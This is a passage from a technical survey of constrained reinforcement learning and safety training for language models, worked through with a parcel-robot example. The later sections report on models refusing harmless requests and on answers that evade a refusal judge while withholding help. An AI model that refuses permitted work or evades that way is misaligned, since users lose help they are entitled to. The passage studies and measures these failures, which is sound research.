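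The post also gives a two-state example in which the best behaviour in one state depends on how often the agent starts in the other. The same effect occurs with the parcel robot if half of its jobs start at a second depot, where the only route is safe. A 2% limit over all jobs then lets it take the short route on 80% of trips from the first depot. The second depot doesn't change either route's task value or chance of a fall, so action values for the fork alone cannot determine how often the robot should take the short route.

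*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same difficulty in a monitoring task. An agent moves between three regions and must spend at least a third of its time in each of the two outer regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in the middle one. The best policy picks at random between the two moves available at each step. A weighted reward gives the agent 1 for each step in the middle, λ₁ for each step in the first outer region and λ₂ for each step in the second. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the agent spends half its time in the middle, the most possible, which leaves too little time for at least one outer region. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the agent stays in the first outer region forever. The right policy is optimal only when λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, but then every other policy is optimal too.

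These results agree with an earlier section, where a cap on the chance of a fall violated the independence axiom. In a related result, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (*Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, 2021) proved that rewards which stay the same over time cannot express every problem in a broad class that includes constrained ones.

A designer might reasonably object to a robot that chooses at random whether to take a dangerous route. Szepesvári acknowledges that random choices make a system harder to explain and to hold to account. Ruling them out lowers the parcel robot's reward by 0.6 per trip, and in general the loss can be as large as the difference between the best and worst policies. It also makes the problem harder to solve. The constrained problem is a linear program when random choices are allowed, so standard methods solve it efficiently, but without them it is NP-hard even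 to check whether any policy meets the constraints. The proof uses a map of N cities and requires a policy whose visits to one city bring exactly the discounted reward of returning every N steps. Such a policy has to tour all the cities without repeating any, and finding such a tour is a well-known hard problem.

Another objection to the 2% limit is that the robot can meet it on average and still have a 5% chance of falling on every short trip. If falls injure bystanders, people along the short route bear all the risk. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that using one multiplier for the whole task cannot guarantee safety in any particular state, because it combines the risks of all states. The paper examines an alternative in which a neural network outputs a separate multiplier for each state, but this tends to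 amplify the oscillations that already affect the single-multiplier method.

### Learning the multiplier

These oscillations come from the way agents usually find the multiplier. After each batch of experience, the agent updates it by

λ ← max( 0, λ + η( average cost − d ) )

where η is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price, which rises while the cost exceeds the limit and can fall when the policy is safer than it needs to be. Safe RLHF applies the same idea to language models.

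Suppose η = 100, the multiplier starts at 0, and each batch contains enough trips for the observed rate of falls to be accurate. A batch on the short route raises λ by 100 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 3, so after ten batches it reaches 30. If the robot takes the short route when the two tie, λ then moves to 33, 31, 29, 32 and back to 30. The robot takes the short route in two of these five batches and the long route in the other three. Its average return is 7.6 and it falls on 2% of trips, which is exactly the designer's limit. But no single batch uses the right policy. A designer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets a robot that either always takes the short route, which breaks the limit, or always takes the long route.

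Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the whole sequence of actions satisfies the constraints in the long run and earns nearly the best possible reward, even if the policy never settles. They propose continuing to update the multiplier after training and including it in the agent's state. The parcel robot would learn to take the short route when λ is 30 or less and the long route when it is higher. The multiplier then records how far past falls have exceeded or undershot the limit. An agent that maximises CVaR needs to track its running total of reward for a similar reason.

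Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested the method on a task where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, respectively. The agent trained on randomly chosen multipliers and updated them only after training. All 100 test runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements.

Other remedies are meant to make the policy converge. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* includes a simulation with one state and two actions, where the best policy picks each action half the time. When the multiplier changed quickly and the policy slowly, the policy converged, but only after worrying oscillations. When the speeds were reversed, the policy kept swinging from one extreme to the other. Szepesvári says nearly all papers that use two speeds have them this way round. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a method by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel based on industrial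 controllers. To reduce overshooting, it adjusts the multiplier according to the current excess cost and its rate of change, as well as the accumulated excess.

### Geibel and Wysotzki's two tables

Geibel and Wysotzki's early algorithm for limiting harm handles the task value more carefully than its critics suggest. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011, first published in 2005) defines the risk of a state as the probability that the agent will eventually enter an error state. Geibel and Wysotzki wanted to maximise the task value while keeping this probability below a limit ω.

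They give two reasons for not simply penalising error states. The designer cannot tell from a penalty how large the risk is. Also, when the return measures the yield of a chemical plant that might explode, it seems inappropriate for it to include a penalty for an explosion that affects human lives.

The risk is itself an expected sum, of a cost that is 1 if the agent enters an error state and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The agent can therefore learn it in the same way as an ordinary value. It keeps one table, Q, for task values and another, Q̄, for risks. It then picks the action with the highest weighted sum,

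ξQ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a)

and settles ties in favour of the higher task value. After each step, it updates both tables:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γQ(s′, a∗) − Q(s, a) ]

Q̄(s, a) ← Q̄(s, a) + α[ c + Q̄(s′, a∗) − Q̄(s, a) ]

Here c is the cost, and a∗ is the action with the highest weighted sum in the next state. The weight ξ starts at 0, so the agent first learns the least risky policy. The algorithm then raises ξ in small steps, and the agent relearns after each one, until the risk in some relevant state exceeds ω.

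With the parcel robot and a limit of 2%, the long route and staying put tie at ξ = 0 because neither carries any risk, and the robot takes the long route for its higher task value. At ξ = 1/30 the short route ties with the long route, but its 5% risk exceeds the limit, so the algorithm stops and keeps the long route. The robot earns 7, although randomly mixing the two routes could earn 7.6 within the limit. Geibel and Wysotzki considered only policies that always take the same action in the same state, for efficiency and to keep the agent's behaviour predictable.

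Dividing the weighted sum by ξ gives Q − Q̄/ξ, so 1/ξ acts as the penalty weight λ. If both tables use the same discount factor, the best policies for the weighted sum are the same as those for the original reward with a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. The algorithm therefore still trades yield against explosions, but the designer specifies an acceptable risk instead of a penalty weight, and the algorithm finds the weight.

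The correspondence fails when only the task reward is discounted. With γ = 0.9, an ordinary penalty for a crash ten steps away counts for 35% of its full amount, while the undiscounted risk counts the crash in full. However, the algorithm may oscillate when it learns from the undiscounted risk, so Geibel and Wysotzki suggest learning from a discounted risk and checking the undiscounted risk against the limit.

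### What the tables showed in practice

Geibel and Wysotzki first tried the algorithm on their grid from earlier sections. It has 36 squares, with 11 error states along two edges, one goal near those edges and another in the opposite corner. A move goes in an unintended direction with probability 0.21. The discount factor was 0.9 and the risk limit was 0.13.

The least risky policy met the limit from all 25 non-error squares, with an average task value of 0.442. The policy that maximised task value averaged 0.46 but exceeded the limit from two squares. Avoiding the excess risk reduced the average task value by at most 0.018, or about 4%. The algorithm stopped at a weight of ξ = 0.64, with a policy between the two that also met the limit from every non-error square. This weight corresponds to a penalty of about 1.6 for entering an error state, against a reward of 1 for reaching a goal.

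The second test was a tank that feeds a chemical plant. Over 16 steps, the agent had to keep the outflow close to 0.8 while random inflows could push the tank's level out of its permitted range. Results were averaged over ten training runs, each followed by 1,000 test runs. When the designer allowed the level to leave its range in 20% of runs, the total squared deviation from the ideal outflow was 0.0076. When the designer allowed only 10%, the deviation rose to 0.020, about 2.6 times as much.

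An analytical method by Li and colleagues had deviations of 0.0123 and 0.0484 for the same two limits. The learning agent had an advantage in this comparison because it could react to the tank's level, while Li's method fixed all the outflows in advance. When the agent also had to fix them in advance, it did better than Li's method at 20% (0.0104) but worse at 10% (0.0622).

The tank also shows that a measure of variability can miss the risk of overflow. Geibel and Wysotzki applied Neuneier and Mihatsch's reweighted errors to the tank, and changing κ had almost no effect on the risk. An agent that always sets the outflow to 0.8 gets a perfect return of 0 every time, however often the tank overflows, so the method has no disappointing returns to reweight.

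In a harder version, the agent also had to control the concentrations of two substances, and the lowest risk it could achieve was 6.2%. A designer who had set a limit of 5% would have learned that the agent could not meet it, whereas with a penalty the agent would have returned a policy without that warning.

### Whether the charge of lost utility fits

For the parcel robot's routes, Geibel and Wysotzki's method preserves the long-term value of each action. García and Fernández are therefore wrong, in this example, to name it as one of two methods that lose "the true long term utility" of actions. The tables list a value of 8.5 and a risk of 5% for the short route, and a value of 7 and a risk of 0 for the long one. The agent combines value and risk only when it chooses, so if the designer changes ξ, the robot can choose again without another trip.

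In longer tasks the charge is partly right, because both updates use a∗, the action that the cautious agent would take next. The task value therefore measures the task return under the policy that maximises the weighted sum. A cautious robot's table contains 7 for the walk to the fork discussed earlier, rather than the 8.5 that a risk-neutral robot could earn. The agent could learn the 8.5 in a third table that always uses the highest task value in the next state, provided it still has data about the short route.

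García and Fernández suggest that it would be interesting to "decouple" Geibel's risk function from the value function. From the context, they seem to mean using the risk only to guide exploration and leaving the objective unchanged, since the original algorithm already stored the two functions separately. This would make the functions more independent, but it would remove the limit on the final policy's risk.

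García and Fernández's summary table, which lists lost utility as a drawback of risk-sensitive criteria but not of constrained ones, is harder to defend. They classify Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm as risk-sensitive because it uses a weighted sum of return and risk, but Geibel and Wysotzki state their problem as maximising value subject to a limit on risk and use the weights only to solve it. If the algorithm were classified by the problem it solves, it would fall under constrained criteria, and the table would not list lost utility as a drawback.

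Many recent constrained methods also store the task value separately. *SGPC* (2026) describes the usual design for agents with neural networks: one network estimates the expected reward Q_r, another estimates the expected cost Q_c, and the policy learns to maximise

Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)

This is Geibel and Wysotzki's formulation, except that the weight is on the other term. If a method instead subtracts λ times the cost from each reward before learning and trains a single network on the result, it no longer has a separate estimate of the task value, even if λ comes from a constraint.

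Under either design, a limit of zero falls stops the robot from gathering data about the short route. With a limit of 2%, the robot still takes the short route on 40% of its trips, so its estimates keep improving. But it learns about the danger only from actual falls. García and Fernández make this objection to Geibel's method, in which the agent must reach error states repeatedly before its risk estimates are good enough for it to avoid them.

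### How designers choose a weight

A designer without a definite limit in mind must choose the penalty weight another way. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did so systematically, testing eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and setting the upper bound at the largest weight that let the agent keep more than 75% of the return it earned with no penalty. In one task, in which a simulated car drives to a goal, no weight met this condition. The paper used the smallest, 0.3, because its return came closest to the threshold, although even that weight reduced the agent's return by at least a quarter.

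The procedure works only if the designer keeps a separate record of the task return.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) compares algorithms by a trade-off ratio, the percentage reduction in cost for each 1% reduction in reward. For the parcel robot, switching entirely to the long route removes all falls and 17.6% of the return, for a ratio of 5.7. The 40% mixture removes 60% of falls and 10.6% of the return, which gives the same ratio, so the ratio provides no basis for choosing between them. The ratio also depends on the zero point of the reward scale. If the company adds a flat 10 to the return of every trip, the ratio for the long route rises to 12.3, although the robot gives up the same amount of return as before.

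### Measured trade-offs

Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym in 2019, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Each task reports the cost separately from the reward, so researchers could compare methods on both. Agents trained without constraints earned high returns but incurred high costs. Simple Lagrangian methods generally kept the cost near the limit, but their returns were much lower.

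Constrained policy optimisation is a more elaborate method that restricts each change to the policy. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, it guarantees that no update exceeds the limit by more than a small error term, but it needs reliable estimates of the cost, which can be hard to obtain. Despite this guarantee, approximation errors led it to break the limits on most tasks in the Safety Gym experiments.

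The CRAX benchmark follows a similar design but runs simulations much faster. It has eight tasks, each with three difficulty levels. Robots must avoid hazards, stay below a speed limit or, in one case, keep certain legs off the ground while carrying out a task. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe learning methods and an unconstrained one, training each for 500 million steps. They repeated most experiments with ten random seeds and evaluated each final policy over 128 episodes. No method was best across all tasks, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved.

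A policy counted as safe in these comparisons if its average cost per episode was below 25. A policy with a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 48 in the rest would pass because its average is 24. The robot's 2% limit has the same weakness, since it lets some trips carry far more risk than others.

A measured trade-off between reward and safety may not show how much reward an agent must give up to be safe. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) compares algorithms on navigation tasks with a cost limit of 5 per episode. All of them could reach the goal when there were no costs. With costs and a single room, most earned more reward than the paper's own method, SafeDSR, and some of those also stayed within the limit. With two or three rooms, only SafeDSR combined high reward with low cost, while most of the others had either high reward and high cost or low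 reward and low cost.

The other cautious agents therefore earned low rewards because they learned poorly under a constraint, not because safety required it. If the parcel robot learned only to stay put, a benchmark would show that avoiding falls lowers reward by 8.5 per trip, although a reduction of 1.5 is enough. Benchmark results show what an algorithm achieved, so the true trade-off curve may lie well above them.

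*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) tests constrained methods on operations research problems, scoring reward and constraint violations separately. It identifies the methods that no other method beats on both measures. Several methods met this standard with different balances of reward and violations, so a designer still has to decide which balance is acceptable. A method that combines a Lagrange multiplier with restricted policy updates met the standard especially often. Agents that reused old experience tended to balance the two measures less reliably, perhaps because their estimates of violations came from outdated policies.

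### Penalties for side effects

All of these methods require the designer to specify in advance what counts as harm. Side-effect penalties are meant to cover harms that nobody has listed. They penalize the agent for changing its surroundings more than necessary, usually by comparing what is still possible after an action with what would have been possible if the agent had done nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018. The agent pays for each state that has become harder to reach than it would have been under inaction. If R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can reach s from x, the penalty in state x is

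average over s of max( R(x₀, s) − R(x, s), 0 )

where x₀ is the state that inaction would have produced.

Suppose the parcel robot can earn 7 by walking around a flower bed or 9 by walking through it. The designer's description of the world has four states, defined by whether the customer has the parcel and whether the flowers are intact. The robot cannot undo a delivery or restore the flowers. Delivering the parcel makes half of the states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Delivering it and trampling the flowers makes three quarters unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75. If the penalty is multiplied by a weight λ, the two routes are worth 7 − 0.5λ and 9 − 0.75λ. The robot walks through the flowers if λ is below 8, walks around them if λ is between 8 and 14, and stays at home if λ is above 14.

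The designer has to choose a weight in the right range, even though the penalty was supposed to work without a list of harms. The same weight also has to suit every irreversible effect. If the world contained a bystander's leg instead of a flower bed, breaking the leg would incur the same penalty as trampling the flowers. The method measures how many options an action removes, but identifying which of them matter requires additional information.

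Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), compares the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, and the agent learns an action value Qᵢ for each of them. Apart from a scaling factor, the penalty is

Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

where ∅ is doing nothing. The absolute value means that the agent pays for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. This discourages it from acquiring power it does not need, but it also penalises useful changes, such as clearing a blocked path.

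In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that randomly generated auxiliary rewards, which contained no information about what the designer cared about, were enough to make agents behave cautiously and still complete the task. In later experiments in SafeLife, a larger environment based on Conway's Game of Life, a single random auxiliary reward was enough to avoid many side effects with a modest loss of performance. These results suggest that the method can work without a carefully chosen list of goals. The designer still has to choose λ, since an agent will do nothing if this weight is large enough.

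Both methods also depend on the baseline the designer chooses. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to prevent changes that people make. In one of Krakovna's examples, such an agent stops a person from eating sushi. If the agent compares the world with what would have happened had it done nothing since the start, it may undo its own good work. In another example, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks, then puts the vase back on the belt because it would have broken had the agent done nothing.

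Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes the reason to put the vase back, but it can also remove the reason to prevent harm from the robot's own earlier actions. Suppose the parcel robot opens a garden gate, and a dog will escape unless the robot closes it again. Once the gate is open, doing nothing already leads to the dog's escape, so the robot incurs no penalty for walking away. The designer can instead predict the escape and penalize the robot when it opens the gate, but closing the gate later must then cancel that penalty, or the robot still has no reason to close it.

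## Safety terms in the training of language models

Side-effect penalties compare an agent's action with a baseline such as doing nothing. Developers of language models use a penalty of similar form, but their baseline is an earlier version of the model. A language model writes text one fragment at a time, drawing each fragment at random from probabilities it computes from the text so far. These probabilities are its policy. For simplicity, we treat a whole answer y to a prompt x as a single action. The episode then ends with the answer, so the answer's task value is its reward.

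### Training on a learned reward

Nobody has a formula for how good an answer is, so developers estimate one from people's choices. This procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe its usual form. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers, which gives them a reference model. The reference model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and people mark the better answer in each pair. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a number r(x, y) that accounts for these choices. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

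σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the rewards differ by 1, people pick the better answer about 73% of the time.

In the last step, reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers score higher. However, the reward model is accurate only for answers like the ones people compared. A language model that maximised the score alone could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates, or give the same high-scoring answer every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the reference model, and look for the policy that maximises

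E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL divergence is another name for relative entropy, which appeared earlier with exponential utility. Here it is the average of log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) over the answers that the trained model writes, and it is zero if the trained and reference models have the same probabilities. The KL penalty, which has weight β, is unusual as a safety term because it guards against errors in the reward and does not depend on whether an answer is harmful.

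### Recovering the reward from the policy

For a single prompt, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

π∗(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log( π∗(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Substituting this for the reward turns the objective, for any policy π, into

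β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π∗)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π equals π∗ and lowers the score otherwise, so π∗ is the best policy.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, whose rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The trained model gives the first answer with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, and the second with probability 0.27. Without the penalty it would always give the first. At β = 0.1 it gives the first with probability above 0.9999.

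With the penalty, the first answer scores 1 − log(0.73/0.5) = 0.62 and the second scores 0 − log(0.27/0.5) = 0.62. An agent that stored only these modified values would have lost the difference between the answers, as the parcel robot did at a penalty of 30 per fall. But the policy still contains the difference, which is log(0.73/0.27) = 1 because the reference probabilities are equal.

Recovery works even if the trained model usually gives the worse answer. If the reference model gives the better answer only 10% of the time, the trained model gives it 23% of the time. Training has multiplied the better answer's probability by 2.32 and the worse one's by 0.853, and the logarithm of 2.32/0.853 is again 1. The penalty strongly affects behaviour here, but no reward information is lost.

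This depends on several conditions:

- The trained policy must be exactly optimal. If training stopped when the first answer in the equal case had a probability of 0.62, the formula would give a difference of 0.49.
- The reference model must be able to produce both answers. If it gives an answer with probability zero, so does the trained model, and the formula contains 0/0.
- The term β log Z is unknown in practice, because it requires a sum over every possible answer. It is the same for all answers to one prompt, so the formula can compare those answers but cannot compare answers to different prompts.
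- Whoever applies the formula needs the reference model and β as well as the trained model.

The unknown constant matters little, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards differing only by a constant for each prompt imply the same human preferences and the same optimal policy. Potential-based shaping leaves a similar constant for each state.

They then used the identity to skip the reward model. If we put the recovered rewards into the formula for human preferences, β log Z cancels, and people should prefer y₁ with probability

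σ( β log( π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁) ) − β log( π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂) ) )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model so that these probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In a test on summarising forum posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF, each at its best setting. The models in these experiments had at most 6 billion parameters.

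The implied rewards can be badly wrong if people compare each pair of responses only once. The data then look as if people would always pick the response they chose, so the fit keeps improving as the reward difference grows. *Suan* (2026) notes that a later variant, identity preference optimisation, keeps this difference from growing without bound. However, *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes severe overfitting in safety training.

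Even under ideal conditions, the formula returns only the reward that the developer used in training, with any deduction for harm already applied.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

A single reward learned from overall preferences mixes helpfulness and harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful in the narrow sense and a refusal is safer, so labellers asked to choose the better answer may disagree about what "better" means. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked labellers to judge the two qualities separately. Labellers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% on a single overall preference.

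The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harm rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which learned to assign positive costs to harmful answers and negative costs to harmless ones. The language model then had to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, using a Lagrange multiplier λ that rose and fell during training.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but found this too hard to enforce by reinforcement learning, so they limited the expected cost instead. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, classifies the first kind of limit as one that holds with probability 1 and the second as one on an expected value. Because costs can be negative, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of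 15 have an average cost of −0.3.

The experiments started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the test prompts. After three rounds of labelling and training, the share fell to 2.45%. Human judges' ratings of the model also rose, by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. These gains are large, but the original model had a lot of room to improve on both measures.

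Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a harmful answer or a refusal. The harmful answer has a helpfulness reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the refusal has 0 for both, and β = 1. With a multiplier of λ, the trained model gives the harmful answer with probability σ(1 − λ). If the developer allows harmful answers 10% of the time, λ has to be 3.2. The 10% policy is then the only optimal one, whereas with the parcel robot's multiplier of 30, every mixture of routes was equally good. The difference comes from the KL penalty, which is larger for a policy that always gives the same answer than for a mixture.

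The recovery formula gives a difference between the answers of 1 − 3.2 = −2.2, which combines helpfulness and harm. To recover helpfulness alone, the developer can add back 3.2 times the cost or use the reward model, which still gives 1 and 0. Safe RLHF therefore preserves the helpfulness values as long as the developer keeps the separate reward and cost models.

Dai and colleagues also compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 also did worse than Safe RLHF. They call the fixed-weight method reward shaping and cite Ng and colleagues, but subtracting a cost is not potential-based, so their guarantees do not apply. The comparison does not show that every fixed weight is inferior, because a fixed weight equal to the right multiplier has the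 same best policy, as in the small example, provided both runs use the same KL penalty and reach their optimum. The adaptive method may have done better because it found an untested weight, or because changing the weight during training helped.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compares Safe RLHF with its own method, PbCRL, and with training on the helpfulness reward alone. The percentages are win rates against the model before reinforcement learning.

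| Training method | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% | 2.78 | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | 4.05 | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | 4.22 | −3.03 |

Both constrained methods earned more reward than the unconstrained one. A constraint cannot raise the best attainable value of an objective, so either the reward-only run did not reach its optimum or the constrained runs drifted further from the reference model. The paper suggests that helpfulness and harmlessness are positively correlated in language models, since training on helpfulness alone also made answers safer. *BeaverTails* (2023) found no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and the safety label. The relationship probably depends on the prompts. An abusive answer to a question about cooking is neither helpful nor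 harmless, but a helpful answer to a question about how to poison someone is harmful.

### Later versions of the constraint

Several later papers try to make the constraint more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the plain limit on average cost with a guarantee that the model meets the limit with high probability. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the oscillating multipliers described in the previous section. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy to satisfy the constraints both during and after training.

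Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs by comparing each percentile of the trained model's costs with the same percentile of the reference model's. A developer can choose which percentiles matter most. Putting all the weight on the highest costs gives a version based on CVaR.

The experiments used a model with 3 billion parameters. According to the cost model used in training, the CVaR version gave safe answers 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. Its highest costs were lower, but its average cost was higher and its answers scored as less helpful. When GPT-4o-mini judged answers to an unfamiliar set of harmful prompts, the CVaR version beat Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and lost in 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. Two of the seven versions had a lower average rate of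 safe answers than Safe RLHF.

The constraint is also weaker than it sounds because it adds up the trained model's improvements over the reference model without subtracting the losses at percentiles where it is worse. With equal weights, a model could meet the constraint by making ordinary answers much safer while its worst answers became more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if no percentile gets worse, and report that such losses typically become negligible as training converges.

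Other successors are designed to use less memory and computation in training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has to train three models, which takes a lot of both. SafeDPO, as *BSO* (2026) describes it, trains directly on preference pairs. If people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, SafeDPO swaps the two so that the safe answer counts as the winner. The swap removes the evidence that people found the unsafe answer more helpful, so nobody can recover that preference from the trained model.

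SACPO, another method that *BSO* describes, trains a model first for helpfulness and then for safety. A developer who kept the intermediate model could in principle apply the recovery formula to each stage separately. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the original model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost only when the model writes an answer.

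### Refusing harmless requests

A language model that refuses every request gives no harmful answers but does none of its work, like the parcel robot that never leaves home. Models can also make this mistake on only some requests, for example by refusing to explain how to kill a computer process because the request contains the word "kill".

Researchers measure such refusals with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for instance, uses 962 prompts from the OR-Bench test and 214 from XSTest. A language model sorts the responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and the score is the percentage of responses that are refusals of either kind.

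The result depends on what counts as a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) includes responses that seem helpful but withhold the main information, or that dwell on risks without addressing the request. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains models with a judge that detects only direct refusals, such as an apology and a statement that the model cannot help. An evasive answer could therefore pass as a non-refusal. The paper averages the judge's verdict with the score of a second reward model that gives higher scores to helpful answers, which should reduce the reward for evasion.

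Recent models seldom fail the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models once on each of 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. Of these prompts, 5,914 were harmless ones from tests of unnecessary refusal. The paper describes the classic tests as close to saturated. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore need not make it refuse everything that resembles them. But these prompts have been public for years, and a test that nearly every model passes cannot show which models are still too cautious with less familiar requests.

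### Losses of capability

Safety training can also make a language model worse at tasks unrelated to harm. All the model's answers depend on the same parameters, so training it to refuse dangerous requests can change how it solves mathematics problems. In a table of action values, the entries are separate, so a penalty for falling on the short route leaves the entry for the long route unchanged.

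*Safety Tax* (2025) measured this effect in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Training these models to reason had made them less safe. Later safety training restored much of the lost safety but significantly reduced accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Training on a dataset of direct refusals improved safety more than training on an alternative dataset, SafeChain, but also reduced accuracy more. *Safety Tax* concludes that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety second.

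*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that inevitably follows from safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the measured drop in reasoning performance, which is zero if performance stays the same or improves. The second definition is better because it lets experiments determine the size of the loss.

Experiments suggest that the loss depends heavily on the method. The survey reports that Lin and colleagues found that RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models worked best of the remedies they tested, although a slight loss remained. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better trade-off, and describes a method that freezes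 the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. If such changes preserve more accuracy at the same level of safety, much of the original loss came from the training data or algorithm and was not necessary for safety.

### Rewarding safe but partial answers

Before OpenAI changed what it rewarded, its safety training taught models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows a weakness of this approach in OpenAI's o3 model, which gave full technical details when asked a neutrally worded question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge but refused when asked for the same information more bluntly.

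For GPT-5, OpenAI scored each answer to a safety-related prompt for helpfulness h and safety s, both between 0 and 1, and used the product hs as the reward. Suppose a full answer has h = 1 and s = 0.2, a general answer without dangerous details has h = 0.6 and s = 1, and a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the general answer gets the highest reward. A refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives gets a higher reward than a bare one, because h includes indirect help.

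However, the product reduces an unsafe answer's reward by at most the answer's helpfulness, so a severely harmful answer and a useless one both get 0. A perfectly helpful answer with a 5% chance of being completely unsafe has an expected reward of 0.95, which is higher than the reward for a certainly safe answer with h = 0.9. A developer who considers severe harm much worse than a useless answer would need a different reward.

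Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one with the new reward, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new reward was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful, and on malicious requests the gain was more than one point on a four-point scale. The scale gives the lowest score to a bare refusal and higher scores to answers that offer safety advice or alternatives, so part of the gain follows directly from what the new reward encouraged.

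Human reviewers provided a more independent check by comparing answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and judged the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of them harmless, automated grading scored the two models equally on safety and the new model about half a point higher on helpfulness. GPT-5 had a larger advantage over o3, but those models also differed in architecture, training data and general ability, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the effect of the reward.

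## Learning task value and risk separately

Safe RLHF estimates helpfulness and harm with separate models, but it combines the two in the reward that trains the language model. In 2005, Law proposed a stricter separation, in which the agent would learn its action values from the task reward alone and risk would affect only how it chose between actions.

### Law's risk-adjusted utility

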